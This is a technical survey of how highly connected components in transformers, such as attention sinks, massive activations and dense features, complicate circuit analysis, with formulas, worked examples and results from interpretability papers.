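# Highly connected components in transformers and their effect on circuit analysis

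## Circuits, and what counts as a highly connected component

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. A transformer takes a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It uses billions of weights, which are learned numbers whose individual roles nobody designed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those weights compute. Much of their work concerns circuits, small groups of internal components that together produce one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

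Finding a circuit is practical only if most components have few connections that matter, but some parts of a trained transformer connect to nearly everything. Many attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. A few entries in the model's internal vectors hold values hundreds of times larger than the rest. These parts are hubs, meaning token positions, channels, neurons or features that affect, or are affected by, far more components than is typical. An experiment that changes a hub also changes much else, which makes the result hard to interpret.

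### The parts of a transformer

At each token position a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries (channels) in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it is the sum of the token's starting embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and layers affect one another only through it. Attention blocks alternate with MLP blocks. In the design of the Llama models, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out in full, each block $F_i$ adds its output to the stream:

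$$x_{i+1} = x_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_i)).$$

Whatever one block adds to the residual stream stays there until a later block adds the opposite. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have added output to the stream as it has dimensions.

RMSNorm rescales the vector to a fixed length before a block uses it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

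where $d$ is the number of channels. Every channel contributes to the divisor, so one enormous channel shrinks all the others.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes from the normalised vector at every position a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and its output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values up to that point:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}})},\qquad o_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{ts}v_s.$$

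The fraction is the softmax. It makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, so a head cannot give zero attention to everything. The layer runs its heads in parallel and adds their outputs.

The MLP transforms each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}x\big),$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of the vector inside the large brackets is a neuron.

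### Circuits and the methods for finding them

The idea of a circuit came from work on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that networks consist of features, which are directions in a layer's activation space, and that weights connect these features into circuits. One example is a curve detector built from simpler line and curve detectors. For language models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation on a task. Its nodes are units such as neurons or features, counted separately at each token position, and its edges are causal influences between them.

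Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The analyst runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one MLP layer, pastes it into a run on the Colosseum prompt, and records how far the scores (logits) of "Rome" and "Paris" move. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of a node $n$ as

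$$I(n)=\mathcal{L}\big(M(x^{\mathrm{clean}}\mid \mathrm{do}(n\leftarrow n(x^{\mathrm{noise}})))\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(M(x^{\mathrm{clean}})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ scores the behaviour and "do" marks the replacement. Pasting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary. The reverse, pasting clean activations into a corrupted run, tests whether it is sufficient, and the two can disagree.

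Each patch costs a full run of the model, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Attribution patching is the cheap substitute. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the score:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x^{\mathrm{noise}})-n(x^{\mathrm{clean}})\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial n}.$$

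Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node at once. In general, the estimate is exact only where the score changes linearly with the activation.

Neurons can be awkward nodes because many respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions, called features, that can serve as nodes instead. In its simplest form it computes feature activations $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the original activation as $\hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b$. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$, where the second term penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*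 (2023) applied the method to small language models such as Pythia-70M.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE in structure, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features therefore stand in for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE's features describe the model's activations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

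An attribution graph uses transcoder features to explain one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the output logits, and error nodes for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the source's activation times the combined weight of the linear paths between them. Ameisen and colleagues make those paths linear by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. Their default pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

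### The locality and sparsity assumptions

Analyzing components one at a time assumes locality, meaning that changing a component alone measures its effect and that the effect runs through few enough paths for a first-order estimate to capture it. Following the analysis in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), let $\delta$ be the change in an activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Attribution patching then misses $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ plus a higher-order remainder. When two components $i$ and $j$ change together, there is a further term $\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\delta_j$, which no single-component experiment can detect. Locality holds to the extent that these terms are small compared with the effects themselves.

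The sparsity assumption is that few components and few connections suffice to explain a behaviour. Arora and colleagues test a circuit $C$ by setting every node outside it to its average over a dataset and asking how much of the behaviour survives:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the score for the circuit, for the full model $M$, or for the model with every node averaged out ($\varnothing$). Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit averaged out and the rest left running. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, and on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 200 neurons came close to both. The sparsity hypothesis in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) is a different claim that often goes by a similar name. It holds that a typical single activation in $d$ dimensions is roughly a sum of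 $k$ feature directions, with $k\ll d$. That could be true even if every active feature affected thousands of others.

A toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda satisfies both assumptions. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which responds to the two words together. Suppose the neuron's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(n+p-1)$, where $n$ and $p$ are 1 if the signal for each word is present and 0 otherwise, and the "Prize" logit is three times this activation. On the clean prompt, the logit is 3. Replacing the head's output with its value from a random prompt sets $n$ to 0, and the logit falls to 0. The gradient with respect to $n$ is 3, so attribution patching predicts a change of −3, which matches the actual change. The head affects the logit through a single path, and nothing else in the model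 matters. The direction of the patch still makes a difference, since restoring the head alone in a fully corrupted run leaves the logit at 0 because the neuron activates only when both signals are present.

In real models, one of the two assumptions can hold while the other fails. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, out of 86,016 in the six layers that hold them, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99 (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is 0 when they are identical). Keeping the six and zeroing nearly everything else in those layers changed the predictions by only 0.053. Yet removing any one of the six did almost no damage, because their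 effects are redundant. The behaviour is sparse, but an analyst who patched the neurons one at a time would probably have dismissed them all.

### Four kinds of hub

The best-known hubs are token positions. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of the token's meaning. Its value vector enters the output of many heads at many later positions, but may be so small that it adds almost nothing.

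Channels of the residual stream can also be hubs. Massive activations are extreme values in a few fixed channels at a few token positions, often the same positions as the sinks. Every later block receives them from the stream, and they make RMSNorm scale down the rest of the vector. A direction that mixes many channels can also be a hub. The usual candidate is the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most.

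Shilov and colleagues call 17 neurons "always on" because each ranks among the five most influential in its layer on more than 20% of prompts. Four of these are in the layers of the "an" circuit, and they stayed active in the test that otherwise kept only the six neurons. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies hub neurons by their number of links in a graph of neuron connectivity. Disabling the top 1% of hub neurons in the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models cut accuracy by 45.4% to 69.8%, with the largest drop in the largest model. A single weight can have effects as widespread if it feeds a massive channel. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues find abnormally large entries of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ in the layers that create massive activations.

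A dictionary feature (one learned by an SAE or transcoder) counts as a hub if it is dense, meaning active on more than about a tenth of tokens, or if it has many edges. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced 4,065 features at one layer of a biology model. The median feature had 284 edges, while 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000 and the top one had 2,138. These counts depend heavily on which features are traced and how. Thirty selected features averaged 1,737 edges in a separate trace that used more cells and covered twelve downstream layers instead of three.

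### Weights, co-activation and causal effect

"Connected" has at least three meanings in this work. One concerns weights. Because the residual stream is linear, the output weights of one component and the input weights of a later one multiply into a virtual weight that joins the two directly. For cross-layer transcoder features it is

$$V_{st}=\Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,\ell},\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle,$$

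with the sum running over the layers between them. Virtual weights require no data, which is also their weakness. Millions of features share a few thousand dimensions, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case in a one-layer transformer, where the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. They could delete the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output and raise the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats.

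Co-activation measures how often two components are active on the same input. It reflects activity on real text, but a component that is active on every input will co-activate with every other active component, whether or not it has any effect. Shilov and colleagues correct for this by scoring each pair of neurons on how far its co-activation count exceeds the count expected from their separate frequencies.

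Causal effect, the change in one component after an intervention on another, comes closest to what a circuit diagram represents. It also takes the most work to measure, and the result depends on the value the analyst substitutes during the intervention.

The measures can give different results even with only five features. Suppose A, B and C are upstream of D and E, which each have the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(4A+B+2C)$. On the prompts of interest, A is never active, B always equals 1, and C equals 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the others. D and E therefore equal 3 when C is active and 1 otherwise.

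| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight to D and E | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of prompts on which it is active together with D and E | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Total change in D and E after a swap with a prompt on which C differs | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Average total change in D and E after setting it to zero | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The hub is A by weight, B by co-activation, and C by patching. Zeroing, which is also a causal test, ranks B and C equally. Ameisen and colleagues combine weight and co-activation by multiplying each virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only the inputs on which the target is active. In this example, that removes A and gives B and C 2 points each. Their other version weights each input by the target's activation, which puts C ahead of B, 3 to 2.

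### Constant hubs and varying hubs

B raises D and E on every prompt, but its value never changes. An analyst can therefore treat it as a bias and rewrite the formula as $\mathrm{ReLU}(4A+2C+1)$. A circuit diagram can leave B out and still show how D and E depend on the input.

Some real hubs look much like this. Sun and colleagues report that massive activations become nearly constant vectors after normalisation, and describe them as "implicit parameters" of the model. In the one-layer transformer, Turner and colleagues examined a feature that is active on newlines. Its largest positive input weights came from token positions, which suggested that it tracked position. But a second positional input, arriving through attention, almost cancelled the direct one (the fitted slope between them was −0.993) and left a roughly constant bias. The feature's largest connections had little to do with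 how it distinguished newlines from other tokens.

The choice of test can determine, without anyone noticing, whether a circuit has to include a constant component. When Arora and colleagues set everything outside a circuit to its average, a constant component keeps its usual value, so the circuit doesn't need to include it. Zeroing would remove the component. Shilov and colleagues zero the neurons outside the circuit but leave the always-on ones in place.

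A hub that varies with the input may carry part of the mechanism. An analyst who discarded C because it connects to everything downstream could not explain why D and E change. Neither importance nor persistence distinguishes a varying hub from a constant one. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* reports that the same neurons rank as hubs across inputs and that accuracy collapses without them, but both findings would also be true of a constant bias. To distinguish the two, an analyst needs to test whether the hub's value differs between inputs and whether later components respond to the difference. Many hubs may have both a large constant part and a small varying one. In a channel whose values are hundreds of times larger than its neighbours', a variation of 1% is still larger than the neighbours' entire values.

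## Finding sink tokens and massive activations in a model

Four measurements from ordinary forward passes are enough to find a model's sink tokens and massive activations. To locate the extreme values, the analyst records the norm of the residual stream at every position and layer, then lists the largest channels at the positions that stand out. Computing the first principal component's share of the variance with and without the first position measures how far these values dominate the activations as a whole. Measuring how much attention each head gives to each position tests whether heads attend to the positions with extreme values.

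Some choices made before the first run affect all four. Many tokenizers insert a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text, and some models behave very differently without it, so the analyst should record whether it is there. The analyst also has to read the residual stream before normalisation, because RMSNorm scales every vector to the same length. Numerical precision matters too, because the largest number in the common 16-bit format is 65,504, and squaring an activation of 300 exceeds it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, computed their principal components in 64-bit arithmetic.

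### Norms and the largest channels

The first step is to measure the activation norm at each layer and position and divide it by the median norm in that layer. Most of these ratios are near 1, but an outlier's may be in the tens. No standard cutoff exists, but the choice often makes little difference. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median. At layers 7 and 18, all three removed the same activations, about 0.8% of the total, and the first principal component's share of the variance fell from over 99% to under 3%. At layer 30, the cutoff of 20 removed nothing and left that share at 75%, while the other two reduced it to 8%. A low cutoff is therefore safer, particularly in late layers.

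The second measurement is to sort the channels at each outlier position by magnitude. The usual criterion comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), whose *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* was the first systematic description of the phenomenon. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer's hidden state (the residual stream at all positions). They describe this definition as loose. For example, the fifth-largest activation they list for Llama 2 7B is 156.9, about 785 times the median, yet they count at most four massive activations in that model. The ratio is more meaningful than the fixed threshold because RMSNorm cancels any change in overall scale. A model with a smaller residual stream could have outliers that work in the same way but never reach 100.

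Sun, Chen and colleagues examined 25 models from eight families. To locate the outliers they used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. Three of their models illustrate the range:

| Model | Channels | Tokens | Two largest magnitudes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first period or newline | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100, 4743 | First token only | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 |
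| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 |

Massive activations appear in the same channels whatever the input, but which tokens have them depends on the model. GPT-2 and MPT have them only at the first token. Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B also have them at delimiters and at certain words with little meaning of their own. In Llama 2 70B, these include the token "2" in some contexts, such as dates. Instruction tuning usually leaves the positions and values largely unchanged, but in Mixtral the newline token loses its massive activations. Adding a BOS token changes nothing in the two smaller Llama 2 models, but in Mixtral some of the massive activations move to it.

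In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. They first appear at layer 4 in the 13B model and at layer 9 in the 70B model. An analyst who sampled only the first or last layer would miss them. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the largest channel (334) grows gradually across the layers.

Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which model compression researchers had described earlier. An outlier feature is a channel with moderately large values at many tokens. The standard definition requires magnitudes above 6 in at least a quarter of layers and 6% of tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such channels in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these channels had massive activations. A value of 2,622 at one token in 4,096 adds only 0.64 to its channel's mean magnitude, so ranking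 channels by mean magnitude can hide a massive activation, while ranking them by maximum magnitude will not.

### Zero against the mean

Finding an extreme value does not show that the model uses it or that it carries information about the text, so Sun, Chen and colleagues tested both with two interventions on Llama 2 7B and 13B. At the layer where the massive activations first appear, they set those few values to zero or to their averages over 100 sequences, then let the rest of the computation run as usual.

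| Intervention | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Perplexity here is the exponential of the average loss per token on WikiText, and accuracy is the mean over five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect, so editing the hidden state does not by itself cause the damage.

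Setting a massive activation to its mean removes only $\varepsilon$, its deviation from that mean on a given input, and the model does equally well without it. The model fails when the activation is set to zero, which removes the mean too. Only $\varepsilon$ could carry information about the text to later layers, so these results suggest that the activation acts as a constant bias.

$\varepsilon$ is large in absolute terms. In Llama 2 7B, the largest activation averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and that standard deviation is hundreds of times the size of a typical activation. Normalisation may explain why removing $\varepsilon$ does no harm. When two channels make up nearly all of a vector's length and rise or fall together, RMSNorm returns almost the same vector each time.

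Still, the test covers two related models and reports averages over general text and five benchmarks. A rare behaviour that depended on $\varepsilon$ would barely change those averages. Before treating the values as constant on a particular task, an analyst should repeat the mean replacement on that task's prompts and check its effect on the task's score.

### PC1's share of the variance

The third measurement shows whether a few extreme values dominate statistics calculated over all tokens. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation and $v_1$ the unit vector along PC1. PC1's share is

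$$w_1=\frac{\sum_t \big(v_1\cdot(x_t-\mu)\big)^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t-\mu\rVert^2}.$$

A small example has five token positions (rows) and three channels (columns), with one massive activation at the first position:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}100&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&-2&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first channel has mean 20, so its deviations are 80 at the first position and −20 at each of the other four. Their squares add up to 6,400 + 1,600 = 8,000. The squares in the other two channels, whose means are zero, add up to 8 and 2. The channels are uncorrelated, so PC1 is the first channel, and it accounts for 8,000/8,010, or 99.9%, of the total variance. All four ordinary tokens have the same coordinate along PC1, so it separates the first token from the rest but doesn't capture how the rest differ from each other.

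Without the first row, the first channel no longer varies. PC1 becomes the second channel, with 8/10, or 80%, of the remaining variance. This share is high only because so few channels are left. With thousands of channels, it is usually a few percent. If the text has a sixth token whose vector is also (100, 0, 0), dropping the first row leaves the same five vectors as before in a different order, so PC1's share is again 99.9%.

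The example also suggests how the share depends on the length of the text. If one token in $n$ has an outlier of size $M$, and the ordinary variance summed over channels is $v$, then for large $n$

$$\frac{w_1}{1-w_1}\approx\frac{M^2}{nv}.$$

Texts four times as long should cut this ratio to a quarter. Delisle and Tan's measurements on Pythia-160M, a small research model, come close to that. PC1's share was 87.6% with contexts of 128 tokens, 66.6% with 512 and 33.0% with 2,049, which correspond to ratios of 7.1, 2.0 and 0.5. The comparison is not exact, because the longest contexts consisted of several texts joined together. Still, a share measured on short prompts is a poor guide to the share on long documents, and shares for different models are comparable only at similar lengths.

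For their main comparison, Delisle and Tan used Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and the middle layer of each model. PC1's share ranged from 0.70 in Gemma 2 9B to 0.999 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The shares for GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Pythia models were all between 0.95 and 0.97. Shares this high can distort the training and scoring of sparse autoencoders.

The share also varies between layers of the same model. In Pythia-160M it is 5% at the embedding, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It then falls to 45% by layer 10 and to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model it stays at around 4% or 5% throughout, so the high share comes from training, not from the architecture or the text alone.

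### Masking the first position

If the first token caused the whole problem, an analyst could simply leave it out. Delisle and Tan tested this by recomputing PC1 without the first position, and then without any special tokens:

| Model | BOS setting | All positions | Without the first | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | default | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | default | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
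| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | default | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | default | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | default | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | none added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Masking works in GPT-2 and, with the default settings, in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share drops from 97% to 3%. It does almost nothing in Qwen 2.5 7B, probably because other positions also hold outliers, as in the six-token example. Counts of high-norm tokens fit this explanation. The passages average a little under 80 tokens, so one outlier per passage would make up about 1.3% of tokens. The actual figures were 1.4% in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.9% (roughly two per passage) in Pythia-1.4B.

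The Llama and Gemma rows show that the answer depends on both the model and the tokenizer setting. Without a BOS token, Llama 3.1 8B still has a dominant PC1, but masking the first position no longer removes it. Gemma 2 2B has no dominant PC1 without a BOS token. With one, dropping the first position helps much less than dropping the special tokens, which is puzzling if the BOS token comes first. Padding in front of shorter texts would produce this pattern, because the test removed whatever was at index zero of the array. Anyone masking "the first token" should check which token the code removes. The Qwen3 results above suggest that selecting positions by norm avoids both problems.

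Position matters for mean replacement too. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 coordinate with its average over all tokens, and separately with its average at the same position. Using the overall average raised the loss of GPT-2 from 3.93 to 4.73 nats and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for each position kept both models within 0.01 nats of their original loss. In the five-token example, the overall average would give every token a value of 20, when the first token should have 100 and the rest should have 0.

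Qwen 2.5 7B's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average, and was still 4.44 with the position averages. This would happen if outliers appear at different positions in different texts, because the average at a fixed position would then mix massive values with ordinary ones. The massive values may still be constant wherever they occur, as in Llama 2, but an analyst would have to find the outlier tokens in each text before replacing their values.

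### Counting sink heads

The fourth measurement concerns attention. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the attention that position $s$ receives in head $h$ of layer $\ell$ from itself and all later positions:

$$\alpha_s^{\ell,h}=\frac{1}{T-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{T}A^{\ell,h}_{ts}.$$

The sink rate for position $s$ is the proportion of all heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

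$$\mathrm{Sink}_s^{\epsilon}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\big[\alpha_s^{\ell,h}>\epsilon\big],$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each. Gu and colleagues use $\epsilon=0.3$ and texts of $T=64$ tokens. They acknowledge that no principle fixes the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict but not very sensitive to text length; the measured rate falls as texts get longer, and falls faster at higher thresholds. For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would give the first one an average of 0.074 at this length, so the threshold is about four times the level expected without any preference.

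By this measure, the first token is a sink in 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B, 97% in Mistral 7B, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in GPT-2 XL. Sinks appeared even in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. The subject of the text had a negligible effect on the rate. Random tokens still gave rates of 70% to 91%, which confirms that the first token attracts attention whatever it means.

When the text was one token repeated 64 times, the rate stayed at 62% in GPT-2 XL but fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. Those models do not add position information to the embeddings, so identical tokens produce identical residual streams. Every position then has the massive activation, and attention spreads across all of them. Prompts with long runs of one token are therefore a poor choice for locating sinks.

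A stricter threshold gives considerably lower rates. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) uses $\epsilon=0.8$ and reports rates of 46%, 73% and 78% for the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. The 8B rate is less than half the 99% found for Llama 3 8B with the looser threshold. The models and prompts differ slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from the threshold, because many heads give the first token only a third or a half of their attention. The stricter threshold also reveals a difference between model sizes that could not show up in rates already close to 100%.

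As with PC1, whether a sink appears can depend on the BOS token. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a BOS token fixed at the start of every context. The model trained with the token had a sink rate of 91%, but removing the token at test time cut the rate to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a BOS token had a sink rate of 65% whether or not the test input began with one. A surprisingly low sink rate may therefore mean only that the analyst left out a token the model depends on.

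Both groups report rates for the first token alone. This would understate the sinks in a model like Llama 2 7B, where Sun, Chen and colleagues saw attention concentrate on the first token and the first period once massive activations had appeared. A head that gave each of these tokens 28% of its attention would not count as a sink head for either, although more than half of its attention goes to sinks. Adding up the attention to all positions flagged by their norms avoids this undercount. Averages for positions near the end of the text need care because they cover very few queries, and the final token's average is just the attention it gives itself.

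### Channel 447 in GPT-2

In the smallest GPT-2 model, with 12 layers and 768 channels, the four measurements agree. The residual stream has an outlier of about 3,000 in channel 447 at the first position, while activations at later positions are typically around a hundred times smaller. The outlier value jumps at the MLP of layer 2. Excluding the first position reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4%. From the middle layers on, much of the attention goes to the first token.

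A small intervention can test whether the channel causes the attention, since agreement between measurements is not evidence of causation. The analyst adds 0.1 to channel 447 at the first position, after normalisation and just before the attention block, so that the other channels keep their values. In layers 4 to 11, this increased attention to the first token for 99.9% of combinations of head and later position. Subtracting 0.1 had the opposite effect.

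The arithmetic behind this is short. If $w_{447}$ is the vector of weights through which a head's key depends on channel 447, the change in a query's attention score for the first token is

$$\Delta=\frac{0.1\;q\cdot w_{447}}{\sqrt{64}},$$

where 64 is the size of each head's query and key vectors. The sign depends only on $q\cdot w_{447}$, and from layer 4 on this product is positive for almost every query. By causal effect on attention, then, a single channel at a single position is a hub for nearly every head in the last eight layers.

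Some of those heads are not sink heads. In the first head of layer 7, channel 447 raises the first token's score, but most queries still have a negative dot product with that token's complete key. The key also includes a bias term, which can outweigh the channel's contribution because the rest of the first token's key is unusually short. Intervening on channel 447 identifies this head, which a count of sink heads would miss.

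The detailed results come mainly from one short prompt, so the 99.9% is not a precise estimate for text in general. The size of the outlier is also less fundamental than it looks. Further training of the released model reduced it from about 3,000 to about 1,000. In a variant that replaced the first position's residual stream with a learned vector after each block, the values at that position stayed between −3 and 3, far below the criterion for a massive activation. Later tokens still gave that position substantial attention, so a search for extreme values alone would have missed this hub.

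## How massive activations arise and draw attention

Adding 0.1 to channel 447 at GPT-2's first position shifts the attention of nearly every head in the later layers, but that experiment covers only the last step of the process. Sun and colleagues traced the process from the start in Llama and Qwen models. Attention in the first layers gives the first token a distinctive vector. An early MLP block responds to that vector with huge values in a few channels, and the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network. RMSNorm then turns the first token into almost the same vector on every text, so its key is almost the same too, and many heads have queries that match that key. Other blocks near the end of the network cancel the huge values.

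### Injection, transport and cancellation

Sun and colleagues count attention and MLP blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks, and the even-numbered ones are MLPs. They call the blocks that create massive activations step-up blocks and those that remove them step-down blocks.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 (MLP of layer 2) | 62 (MLP of layer 31) |
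| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8 and 10 (MLPs of layers 4 and 5) | 54 and 55 (MLP of layer 27, attention of layer 28) |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 (MLP of layer 7) | 70 and 72 (MLPs of layers 35 and 36) |

The blocks in between also write to these channels, but their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. The extreme values persist in the residual stream until a step-down block adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

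*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the layer where massive activations first appear in ten models, always between layers 2 and 7. Its entries for Qwen2.5 7B (layer 4) and Qwen3 8B (layer 7) match the table. It places the jump in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 6, but *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) places it within the first two layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also locates the responsible MLP in layer 2 of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The three papers use different criteria for the jump, which may explain the disagreement. For work on Llama 3.1, it is safer to measure the layer directly.

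### An MLP that squares its input

The gated MLP in these models multiplies two linear functions of its input, and this is how a modest difference between tokens can become an enormous one. Let $x$ be the normalised input, with length $\sqrt d$. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the rows of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ that belong to neuron $i$, and let $D_{ki}$ be the entry of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ that connects neuron $i$ to output channel $k$. The output in channel $k$ is

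$$y_k=\sum_i D_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

For large positive inputs, SiLU changes almost nothing: SiLU(5) is 4.97. For large negative ones it returns almost zero: SiLU(−5) is −0.03. Sun and colleagues assume that SiLU acts roughly as the identity for tokens with massive activations. The output then becomes a quadratic form:

$$y_k\approx\sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)=x^{\top}U_k\,x,\qquad U_k=\sum_i D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^{\top}.$$

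Only the symmetric part of $U_k$, $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^{\top})$, affects the result. In Llama 2 7B, $S_k$ has one eigenvalue far larger than the rest if $k$ is a massive channel, and no such outlier if it is an ordinary one. Call this eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, its unit eigenvector $s$, and the angle between $s$ and the input $\theta$. Then

$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

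In Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 channels, an input in a random direction gives an average output of $\lambda_k$. An input with a cosine of 0.5 gives $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$, and a perfectly aligned one gives $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$. RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length, so an input only needs the right direction to produce a large output.

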